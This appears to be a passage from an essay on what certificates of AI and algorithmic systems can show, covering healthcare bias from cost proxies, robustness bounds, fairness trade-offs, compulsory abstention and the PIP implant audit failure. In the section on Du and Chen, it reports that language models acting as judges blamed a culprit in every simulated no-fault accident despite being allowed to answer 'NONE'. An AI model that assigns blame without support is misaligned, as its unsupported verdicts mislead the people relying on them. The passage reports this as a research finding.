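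The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with their health, as measured by diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure.

The score predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. But at the cut-off for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

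This happened because Black patients cost \$1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and worse treatment by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. A certificate that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups would have been roughly correct.

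To estimate the effect on who got help, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new programs on the same kind of data, changing only the quantity each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

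| Quantity to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of quantity only modestly affected how well the programs found expensive or ill patients, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors made many of the final decisions but corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

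The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and again found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, a total excess of 48,772. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced predicted cost with an index that combined predicted cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

There was some reason to use cost, since one aim of the programmes was to save money. The number of chronic conditions probably still understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because they get fewer diagnoses. Using either measure also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care, which may not be true of someone whose illnesses no longer respond to treatment. But the hospital's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and the evidence against using cost for that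 purpose is strong.

Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such problems earlier. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a score predicts outcomes related to its intended construct better than outcomes related to a different one. For the care programme, the test could check whether the score predicts illness better than it predicts spending. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity, using a sample of 1,024 patients, can identify the least distorted of the three quantities in the table. For both methods, someone must first suggest the alternative outcomes.

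### Robustness and meaning

Many certificates for AI systems concern robustness, the guarantee that a small change to the input won't change the output. Proving this requires a numerical definition of "small". For text, *CluCERT* (2025) counts how many tokens (words or pieces of words) have changed, while *AdaptDel* (2025) counts the deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

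Suppose a program sorts drug instructions by whether the patient has to eat, and a certificate guarantees that changing any one word of "Take this drug with food" won't change the program's answer. The program will then give the same answer for "Take this drug without food", so it must be wrong about one of them. The certificate also doesn't cover "Eat something before you swallow the tablet", which means nearly the same as the first sentence but differs from it by more than one word.

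Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this problem with images of handwritten digits. They used a program that was certified, for 87% of test images, to give the correct answer and keep it if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within that limit so that people would see a different digit. The program agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and only 12% of those altered by hand.

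The program's answer still stayed the same, as the certificate guaranteed. The mistake was assuming that changes within the limit never turn one digit into another. A lower limit makes this less likely. At 0.3, people saw a different digit in 26% of the images altered by hand, compared with 88% at 0.4. But a certificate with a lower limit doesn't rule out failures on larger changes that a person would ignore, such as a slight shift of the whole digit.

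One might hope to find a better measure of distance, by which images of the same digit are always closer together than images of different digits:

$$\text{dist}(x, x_{\text{same}}) < \text{dist}(x, x_{\text{different}}).$$

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as recognising the digits perfectly. Given the measure, you could keep one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. By the inequality, that label would always be correct. So anyone who could build the ideal measure wouldn't need the certified program. An imperfect measure may still work well enough, but someone has to compare it with human judgement.

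A certified region can also be too small to matter. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) describes proofs that an edit to a small neural network removes one skill and preserves others. The proofs cover every point in a region around a text's embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents the text. But changing a single token moves the embedding about 324 times as far as the region extends, so the region contains no text made by swapping a token. The paper acknowledges that robustness to such swaps is a different property. Its claim that the certificate can replace a test set therefore seems too strong where people will type texts other than the ones certified.

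### The embedding pilots

Search systems often compare the embedding of a question with those of documents and return the closest ones. Koomullil certifies a limit on how much these comparisons can change when a question is reworded. The system's developer supplies a list of rewordings that keep the meaning and a list of edits that change it. Let $R_{\text{inv}}$ be the greatest distance that any listed rewording moves the question's embedding. Koomullil proves that these rewordings change the question's similarity to any document by at most $R_{\text{inv}}$. If a document's similarity to the question is more than $R_{\text{inv}}$ above the threshold for returning it, the system will also return it for every listed rewording.

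A program that gave every text the same embedding would have $R_{\text{inv}} = 0$, the best possible result, and would be useless. Koomullil therefore adds a separate condition for usefulness. If $R_{\text{sig}}$ is the smallest distance by which any of the meaning-changing edits moves the embedding, the condition is

$$\Delta^2 = R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2 > 0.$$

Every change of meaning must move the embedding further than any rewording does. The bound on similarity is sound whether or not this condition holds.

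Koomullil tested the condition on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, with 25 rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits for each. The condition held for 30% of the questions with one embedding program and 20% with another, far below his targets of 80% and 60%. In a second test on 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens each, it held for all 64 with the first program and 63 with the second.

He attributes the difference to length. Adding "not" to a short question changes one word, while a thorough rewording changes most of them, and embeddings of short texts largely reflect the wording. The condition held most often, for 97% of questions, when the rewordings changed only minor features such as punctuation and the edits swapped one name for another. It held for only 45% when the rewordings were thorough and the edits changed a single detail, such as a date. He warns that this matters for clinical doses,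 where one changed number can be critical.

The results for paragraphs are encouraging, but 64 is a small sample and none of the texts were clinical records. The figures also depend on the lists, because adding a rewording can only raise $R_{\text{inv}}$, which makes the condition harder to meet.

Users probably care most about whether they would get the same documents if they phrased their question differently. Rewording changed the ten closest documents in 81% to 85% of cases for the short questions and 63% to 73% for the paragraphs. The certificate was poor at identifying these cases, even for the paragraphs, where the condition for usefulness nearly always held. Koomullil measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, and found scores between 0.13 and 0.15 in both tests.

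### Validity cases

In October 2026, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, proposed that institutions should have to justify such measurements before relying on them for important decisions about people. They call the justification a "Validity Case". It has to answer seven questions:

- What exactly is the claim, and which people, setting and period does it cover?
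- Do the observations support that meaning, and whose outcomes are missing from the data?
- What could undermine the inference, such as an omitted factor?
- Why does the evidence apply to the people and setting in question?
- How much reliance does the evidence justify?
- Who has to answer a challenge, and can they correct the decision?
- What changes would require new evidence, and who can suspend the system?

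In the main example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically if a program predicts that they will leave within a year. The program was accurate for past employees, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. But people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, and the employer has no employment records for the applicants it turned away. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence. The assessor would also block automatic rejection until the employer had evidence that the predictions work for all applicants and that rejecting people on this basis improves recruitment.

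More records of the same kind wouldn't settle the question of diligence, just as repeating the dye test couldn't settle which groundwater model was right. The employer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a study of why people leave.

Validity is sometimes much easier to establish. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of programs that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and researchers have compared one program's answers with those of ophthalmologists. This evidence supports using the program to detect the disease, but not yet to decide on treatment in a particular clinic.

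The main objection is that people disagree about what some constructs mean, and evidence alone can't resolve this. Fairness is the standard example. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, it flags 80% of those whom the police later rearrest, and 80% of those it flags are later rearrested. If the police rearrest 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, the program wrongly flags 10 of the other 50 people in the first group (20%), but only 4 of the other 80 in the second (5%). The program's makers can call it fair because a flag means the same in both groups. Its critics can call it unfair because people who aren't rearrested are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the similar dispute over COMPAS was about values, although both sides presented it as a dispute about mathematics. Certification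 could confirm either side's figures, but not which definition of fairness is right.

Mukundan and colleagues accept that standards of evidence involve value judgements, and that no universal level of accuracy establishes validity. They also say their proposal is untested and that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. But some measures are more defensible than others, even when people disagree about values. Once a hospital has said it wants to find the sickest patients, whether cost identifies them is largely a factual question.

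They also don't want regulators to treat validation as a one-time certificate, because a new model, patient population or workflow may require new evidence. Using a measure can also make it less valid. Jacobs and Wallach write that when American school districts began to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Even if the scores had measured teaching well at first, they would have measured it less well as teachers adapted, although the formula stayed the same.

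## Harm, thresholds and when to withhold a verdict

A claim can be probably true and still too doubtful to act on. The error budget for the dosing system put the share of true outputs at 0.90 or more. To decide whether that is enough to give the drug, a doctor also has to weigh the harm of giving it to someone whose kidneys can't clear it against the harm of withholding it from someone whose kidneys can.

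### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid such questions either. Evidence never completely proves an empirical hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

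Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes the compromise that this argument upset. Philosophers had separated the discovery of hypotheses from their justification, which was to rest on reason and evidence alone. Rudner argued that justification itself involves an ethical judgement.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A doctor vaccinating children should demand more confidence that a polio vaccine contains no active virus than a vet using it on animals. Both can use the same reported probability, even though no single verdict would suit them both.

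Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 90% confident of something doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis about one's confidence. That seems right about a person's own opinions, but a published probability also depends on many earlier decisions. In a 2000 paper, Douglas discussed studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes a study more likely to raise a false alarm and less likely to miss a real danger.

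In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers must report their results. For example, if an official scale offers only "likely" and "very likely", an adviser whose confidence falls near the boundary must either overstate or understate the evidence.

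Jeffrey's advice suits certificates fairly well. The developer of the dosing system can publish the 0.90 figure and let each hospital decide what to do with it. But the figure also depends on judgements. Someone estimated a 3% chance that a premise is false, and a more cautious person might have said 5%, which would lower the bound to 0.88. A system that returns only "Asserted" leaves the hospital with less to decide, because someone has already chosen how much support is enough.

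### The threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the patient's clearance is at least 30 mL/min. If the doctor gives the drug and the clearance is lower, that is a false positive, with cost $a$. If the doctor withholds the drug and the clearance is high enough, that is a false negative, with cost $b$. The expected cost of giving the drug is $(1-p)a$, and the expected cost of withholding it is $pb$. Giving it is at least as good when $(1-p)a \leq pb$, which rearranges to

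$$p \geq \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

| Cost of a false positive | Probability needed | Is a certified 0.90 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a false negative | 0.50 | Yes |
| 9 times as much | 0.90 | Yes, just |
| 19 times as much | 0.95 | No |
| 99 times as much | 0.99 | No |

The "No" in the last two rows means that the certificate doesn't show that giving the drug is the better choice. Giving it could still be right, because 0.90 is a lower bound and the real probability could be above 0.95.

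The same formula can also support acting on weak evidence. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) cites estimates that, in programs that predict reoffending, a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. At a ratio of 15, under the formula, a court should treat a defendant as high-risk if the chance of reoffending is just 6.25%, although about 15 out of 16 people at that level won't reoffend. Many people would reject this conclusion, and they have good reason to consider who is harmed. In the dosing case, either mistake harms the same patient, who can say which he fears more, but in the criminal case a false positive harms the defendant and a false negative harms somebody else. Weighing these harms therefore requires a moral decision about how much harm to one person is justified to prevent harm to another.

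### The dosing limit of 30

The hospital compares the limit of 30 with an estimate, so it has to allow for errors in the estimate. Suppose that the true clearance is within 15 mL/min of the estimate for 90% of patients, as in the earlier example, and that errors in both directions are equally common and their size doesn't depend on the estimate. Then the true clearance is more than 15 mL/min below the estimate for 5% of patients.

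If wrongly giving the drug and wrongly withholding it are equally harmful, an estimated clearance of 30 is high enough to give it. If wrongly giving it is 19 times as harmful, the hospital needs to be 95% sure that the true clearance is at least 30, so it should require an estimate of at least 45. With the same calculation and medical limit, an 80-year-old man with an estimate of 41.7 would get the drug in the first case but not in the second.

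The harm from withholding a drug or giving too much of it depends on what the drug is for. Withholding an antibiotic from someone with a life-threatening infection could be worse than giving too much, whereas withholding a drug for mild pain usually isn't. Using a single rule for both drugs would repeat the mistake Jeffrey complained about.

Doctors also have more than two options, such as giving a lower dose or measuring the clearance directly. Take $a = 19$ and $b = 1$, and suppose that a direct measurement settles the question with a loss of 0.2, including the loss from delay. When $p$ is 0.90, the expected loss is 1.9 from giving the drug, 0.9 from withholding it and 0.2 from measuring, so the doctor should measure. In general, measuring is best whenever $p$ is between 0.2 and about 0.99. This range shrinks as the loss from measuring grows, and disappears when that loss reaches 0.95.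 People should therefore often postpone a verdict when a test with a small loss is available, but they may have no reason to in an emergency.

This calculation treats all false positives alike, but wrongly certifying a clearance as "at least 30" probably does little harm if the true value is 29 and could be disastrous if it is 10. A certificate that only confirms "at least 30" doesn't help the doctor distinguish these cases, so a certified range would be more useful.

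### When definitions of harm conflict

Harms are hard to compare, especially when people disagree about what counts as harm. In the earlier example of two groups of defendants, the program wrongly flagged 20% of the people in the first group who were not rearrested, and 5% of the people in the second group who were not rearrested. Only a program that predicted perfectly could have avoided this kind of conflict.

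Let $r$ be the share of a group whom the police later rearrest, $d$ the share of those people whom the program flags, and $v$ the share of flags that turn out to be right. In a group of $N$ people, the program correctly flags $drN$. For each correct flag there are $(1-v)/v$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-r)N$ people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

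$$\text{FPR} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times d.$$

If $v$ and $d$ are the same in both groups but $r$ differs, the false positive rates have to differ.

Chouldechova applied this equation to COMPAS, using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida. The recidivism rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk score, as the news organisation ProPublica had found, though such a score was about equally reliable for both groups. For illustration, take a program that flags 65% of future reoffenders in each group, and whose flags are right 65% of the time:

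| | 51% reoffend | 39% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 65% | 65% |
| Reoffenders flagged | 65% | 65% |
| Others wrongly flagged | 36% | 22% |

To bring the 36% down to 22% while keeping its flags right 65% of the time, the program would have to miss 60% of the future reoffenders in the first group, compared with 35% in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

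- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% are later rearrested.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are later rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same rate of rearrest. Let $x$ be the average score of those later rearrested and $y$ the average score of the others. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its rate of rearrest, $r$, so $r = rx + (1-r)y$, or $r(1-x) = (1-r)y$. Suppose half of the first group and a fifth of the second are rearrested. Then $1-x = y$ for the first group and $1-x = 4y$ for the second. Both equations hold only if $y = 0$ and $x = 1$, so everyone who is later rearrested scores 1 and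 everyone else scores 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is close to perfect or the two rates are close to equal. The theorem applies to judges' own estimates as well as to software, because it doesn't depend on how the scores were produced.

A regulator could ask for a certificate that a program meets any one of these conditions, and a checker could confirm it. But a person who is wrongly flagged may suffer or benefit, depending on what the flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone flagged and the minimum to everyone else. If those penalties are 12 and 6 months, people in the first group of the illustration above who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.84 months more than such people in the second. If a flag brings extra support instead, as in the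 health-care programme, a higher false positive rate means more people get help they didn't strictly need.

The cost threshold doesn't settle the dispute. If the scores are calibrated and the costs are the same for everyone, the formula gives both groups the same threshold, and their false positive rates will usually be unequal. Someone who thinks this inequality is itself a harm has to include it among the costs, and no theorem can determine how much it should count.

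### Harm without a broken rule

If people can't agree on how to weigh harms, they might at least ask a system to certify that everyone involved followed the rules, which is narrower than certifying that no harm occurred. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a method for assigning responsibility when a group of AI agents or robots causes an accident. The method stores the agents' signed messages in a record that reveals tampering. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent broke a registered duty and its conduct contributed to the harm.

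The duties in Du and Chen's account are "content-determined", meaning that an auditor without an answer key can judge an agent using only the agent's own messages (or its failure to send a required one) and the information it had received. Du and Chen call a standard of this kind sound if it passes all conduct that complies with the duties, and complete if it catches every case in which an agent's output was wrong and caused the harm. They prove that no such standard can be both where honest errors exist, meaning that an agent can comply with its duties and still cause harm by giving a wrong answer.

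The proof needs only one honest error. A sound standard must pass it because the agent complied, but a complete standard must catch it because the answer was wrong and caused harm, so no standard can be both sound and complete.

The hospital can't avoid this problem either. Suppose the bedridden man's records are identical to those of a man with ordinary muscle and healthy kidneys. If nobody's duties include asking about muscle, a system that approves both doses complies in both cases but harms the bedridden man. An auditor who sees only the records must give both approvals the same verdict. The hospital could sensibly respond to the accident by adding a duty to check for muscle loss. This would catch this error, but other honest errors would remain.

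Du and Chen also argue that a standard that closed this gap would amount to an answer key. An auditor could take any question, write a record in which an agent reasons to a proposed answer, and check whether the record meets the standard. The first result already rules out a standard that is both sound and complete, so this argument is most useful as a warning about a weaker aim. A standard that only had to catch every harmful wrong answer and pass every right one would still have to encode which answers are right.

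In Du and Chen's experiments, changing the registered duties while keeping the causal facts fixed reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of verdicts. A certificate that an agent "was not at fault" is therefore of little use without the list of duties. Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Their method blamed no one, while language models acting as judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". Du and Chen built the benchmark to match their own theory of responsibility, so their method's perfect score isn't strong evidence about real accidents. The language models' results are more worrying, because they suggest that allowing a model to abstain doesn't ensure that it will.

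### No certificate, no verdict

Jülich wants to make abstention compulsory when a system has no adequate certificate for "Asserted" or "Denied". On a high-stakes question it must then return "Undetermined" and give one of four classes of reason:

| Reason class | What is missing | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| U-EVIDENCE | The sources don't justify either answer | Two blood tests from the same morning disagree |
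| U-SCOPE | The case, or the origin of a record, fails the declared conditions or nobody can verify it | The blood sample may belong to another patient |
| U-MODEL | The certified bounds fall on both sides of the threshold | The estimated clearance is between 28.6 and 30.3 |
| U-COMPUTE | The system found no certificate within its budget of time and computing power | A proof about a neural network runs out of time |

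The classes are useful because each calls for a different response. The hospital can repeat the blood test in the first case and check the patient's identity in the second. In the third it needs a more precise measurement, and in the fourth a longer computation may be enough.

Jülich illustrates the rule with an imaginary chatbot that citizens ask whether a minister took bribes in return for oil leases. The chatbot scores the support for the accusation, and the threshold is 0.7. With only press reports and leaked documents, the certified range is 0.42 to 0.81, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined". After a congressional committee publishes documents and sworn testimony, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.84 and the chatbot may assert that the accusation is warranted. If an inquiry had cleared the minister, the range might have been 0.12 to 0.29, and the answer would have been "Denied".

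According to Jülich, the threshold of 0.7 has to come from a legal, democratic or professional process because mathematics can't supply it. He thinks that stating it openly lets people challenge it. The formula relating the threshold to the harm of each kind of error could help them do so. If the score were a probability, a threshold of 0.7 would imply that a false accusation is $0.7/0.3$ (about 2.3) times as bad as failing to make a true one. Someone who thinks the ratio should be 9 could then argue for a threshold of 0.9. However, Jülich's score measures evidential support and needn't be a probability, so whoever sets the threshold would first have to find out how often accusations with a given score are true.

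Jülich proves a short lemma to show that the third answer isn't optional. It concerns an interface that answers either "Asserted" or "Denied" for every case within its declared scope. Each answer comes with a certificate, which the checker accepts only if it establishes the answer. Anyone can then decide any case in the scope by running the interface and checking the certificate. If no such decision method is available, the interface must sometimes abstain or give an answer without adequate support.

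The lemma concerns formal questions, such as the one left open by rounding a creatinine value to 1.7. It doesn't imply that a yes-or-no interface could reveal the state of a patient's kidneys.

Jülich calls the lemma "intentionally elementary", and it leaves designers a lot of freedom. They can avoid some abstentions by using more resources to get tighter bounds, or by declaring patients near the limit out of scope. The second method doesn't help those patients, who still get "Undetermined", but for a different reason. Jülich acknowledges that a vendor could manipulate the abstention rate by adjusting the scope, the budget or the rules for certificates, and he wants outside auditors to control changes to them.

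He also insists that designers may not tune abstention to trade fewer answers for fewer errors. Under his rule, once the scope, rules and budget are fixed, the system must abstain whenever it lacks a certificate. But somebody has to choose all three, and a sensible choice would take into account the harm from errors and delays. His rule therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, though it stops a company from quietly changing those choices after it sees the results.

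### The cost of abstaining

If a system returns "Undetermined", a patient who waits for an answer goes without the drug. Jülich accepts that frequent abstention can make a system less useful and that frustrated users may turn to fluent models without such constraints. He replies that in high-stakes domains unwarranted confidence is frequently more harmful than restraint, and that frequent abstention often reveals weak evidence or loose bounds that people ought to know about.

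This is a good reply when waiting does little harm. In the minister's case, a few weeks of "Undetermined" while a committee investigates does less damage than a false accusation. The reply is much weaker when waiting would do nearly as much harm as the worse decision, as it might for a patient with a severe infection. Jülich himself notes that an automatic braking system has little time to search for a certificate. Its designers therefore need a rule for whether the car brakes when it has no certificate.

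Abstention can also harm some groups more than others. Suppose a hospital has 800 patients with ordinary muscle and 200 frail patients. If the system abstains for 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, it abstains 100 times, 60 of them for frail patients. Frail patients make up a fifth of the total but suffer most of the delays, even though the system has never made an unsupported claim about any of them.

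Jülich himself warns that abstaining could worsen existing injustices, because he expects groups with little data, or with systematically mismeasured data, to get more than their share of "Undetermined" verdicts. He therefore wants institutions to record abstention rates for each group and to guarantee timely access to further review and a way to challenge the result.

The guaranteed review is the more important half of the proposal, because recording the abstention rates would reveal the problem without shortening anyone's wait. The unequal rates would matter much less if every "Undetermined" for a frail patient led to a direct measurement the same day. If these patients were put on a waiting list instead, many might be better off with a doctor's uncertified judgement. Equalising the rates by abstaining more often for patients with ordinary muscle would not be an improvement, since those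 patients would then wait for no medical reason.

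## How institutions and users read a certificate

Suppose the company that sells the dosing system advertises it as "certified". A doctor can't tell from the word whether a checker verified each calculation, a laboratory tested the system on real patients, or an auditor visited the company and read its procedures. Most certificates that people see come from institutions that test or audit, and they show something different from what a proof shows.

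### What an institution attests

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that "specified requirements are fulfilled". In certification, a third party independent of both seller and buyer attests to the result. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI, gives a similar definition. Neither definition fixes the requirements. One requirement could be that a dosing program agrees with direct measurements for 95% of patients, or only that its maker keeps a record of complaints.

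Some bodies certify a product by testing it. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) describes an American standard for baby walkers. Testers measured how hard it was to tip a walker over when it ran into an obstacle or when a child leaned out. These tests couldn't show whether a baby would fall down the stairs, so the standard later added tests with moving walkers. Canada banned baby walkers. The standard had helped there too, because regulators could see that even well-made walkers were dangerous.

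Other bodies certify a management system, meaning the way a company works. Auditors typically read the company's written procedures, visit to see whether staff follow them, and return periodically. ISO/IEC 42001 is such a standard for organisations that develop or use AI. A certificate under it covers how the organisation manages AI, so it doesn't show that any particular answer is true.

Wassyng and colleagues find it strange that regulators test baby walkers themselves but judge pacemaker software mainly by how its maker developed it. They argue that a good process can never give enough confidence in the product. One advantage of auditing the process is that the audit can cover products the company hasn't made yet, but only if the company keeps following the process.

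Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, explain that EU law sets essential requirements for a type of product and leaves the technical details to "harmonised standards" written by standards bodies. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a product that meets the standard also meets the corresponding requirements. Manufacturers may show compliance in other ways, but most use the standard.

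Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard may presume that its high-risk AI system, such as one that scores loan applicants, meets the Act's requirements that the standard covers. These requirements concern matters such as risk management, data and accuracy, and have not yet taken effect. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers will assess their own systems without an outside body.

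The presumption is that the system complies with the law, not that its outputs are true. Suppose a standard requires providers to measure accuracy properly and declare the result. A system with a declared accuracy of 90% could comply fully even though one in ten of its outputs is wrong.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of silicone breast implants. EU law put these implants in the highest risk class, so PIP couldn't sell them without the approval of a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has put forward to assess such products. Manufacturers choose their own notified body, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a private German company. TÜV had to examine the design file, audit PIP's quality system and check periodically that PIP was following it.

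The approved design used medical silicone gel. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, PIP's managers decided around 2000 to save money by filling some implants with a much cheaper industrial gel. The managers kept purchases of this gel out of the company's books and falsified invoices.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French authorities established the fraud in 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP had used the industrial gel at random, so a woman had to have her implants removed to find out what they contained.

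PIP went bankrupt, and many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. A German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because it thought TÜV's work served only to get products onto the market, not to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the rules required.

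The EU court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But it must be alert, and if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages. A certificate meant to protect patients could therefore be valid even if no one had opened an implant.

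Four months later the German court ruled against Schmitt because it couldn't find, from the facts she had submitted, that TÜV knew or should have known of the problem before she received her implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that announced visits alone would uncover such a fraud, and they note that certification largely depends on firms being willing to follow the rules.

French courts disagreed for years. In May 2023 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) that documents the auditors could see had contained warning signs. PIP's recorded purchases of approved gel were too small for the number of implants it was making, and in 2004 it recorded none. Auditors from TÜV's French company had also found serious and recurring problems with sterilisation and complaints, but they played these down and recommended keeping the certification.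 The Cour de cassation also relied on an appeal court's finding in a companion case that the audit of 24 to 26 November 2004 should have caught the mismatch in the accounts.

This check needs only simple arithmetic. To use invented figures, a factory that makes 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its books show only 10 tonnes of approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else. The certificate depended on PIP using the gel named in its design file, and the auditors didn't check this against the accounts.

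Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that an appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each.

The Cour de cassation also found that the CE mark, which PIP put on its implants, inspires users' trust, even outside the EU, because it is meant to assure them that the product was made under strict controls. Patients had good reason to read it that way, but few could have known that the controls behind the mark were mostly checks on a company's procedures.

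### Certified software in aircraft

PIP cheated, but a certified product can be faulty even when everyone is honest. Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, asks whether one could prove that software conforming to DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, is correct, by which she means that it does what the system's requirements demand.

Certifiers usually can't verify this directly, so they check a list of objectives for each stage of development, from the requirements through the design and source code to the program that runs on the aircraft. One objective is that the detailed requirements are accurate and consistent.

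Wiels compares this to abstraction, a technique in which a verifier replaces a hard problem with a simpler one. For example, you can tell that $-7 \times -3$ is positive from the signs of the two numbers. This abstraction is sound because any answer it gives is right. It is also imprecise, because you can't tell from the signs alone whether $7 + (-3)$ is positive. A verifier that uses only the signs would therefore raise a false alarm about this sum, even though it is positive.

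Wiels reports that certification under DO-178 is practical, though expensive, and that nobody complains much about false alarms. But people have found bugs in certified software, so meeting the standard's objectives doesn't guarantee correctness. She can't tell whether the assessors in those cases applied the objectives too loosely or the objectives themselves have a gap. To find out, someone would have to state the whole standard formally.

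An unsound method can still provide strong evidence, and the aviation record Rushby cites suggests this one does. But even a proof of Wiels's theorem wouldn't rule out flawed requirements like those behind the Airbus A340's fuel problem.

### What a label does to its readers

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues studied how the public responds to certification labels by interviewing 12 people and surveying 302 others chosen to match the census (*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, 2023). In the survey, a label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance.

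The label seems least suited to showing whether the outputs are right, yet it raised trust most where a wrong output would do the most damage. The survey measured what people said about described situations, not what they did with a real system. It also didn't test whether the label helped them tell accurate systems from inaccurate ones.

Labeling some items can affect how people see the unlabeled ones. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The table shows the results for false headlines.

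| Labels that people saw | Would share false headlines marked "false" | Would share unmarked false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "False" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" on some false headlines and "true" on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that had them, but they made people more willing to share the false headlines the checkers had missed. Another experiment, with 5,271 people, found that warnings also made unmarked headlines seem more accurate.

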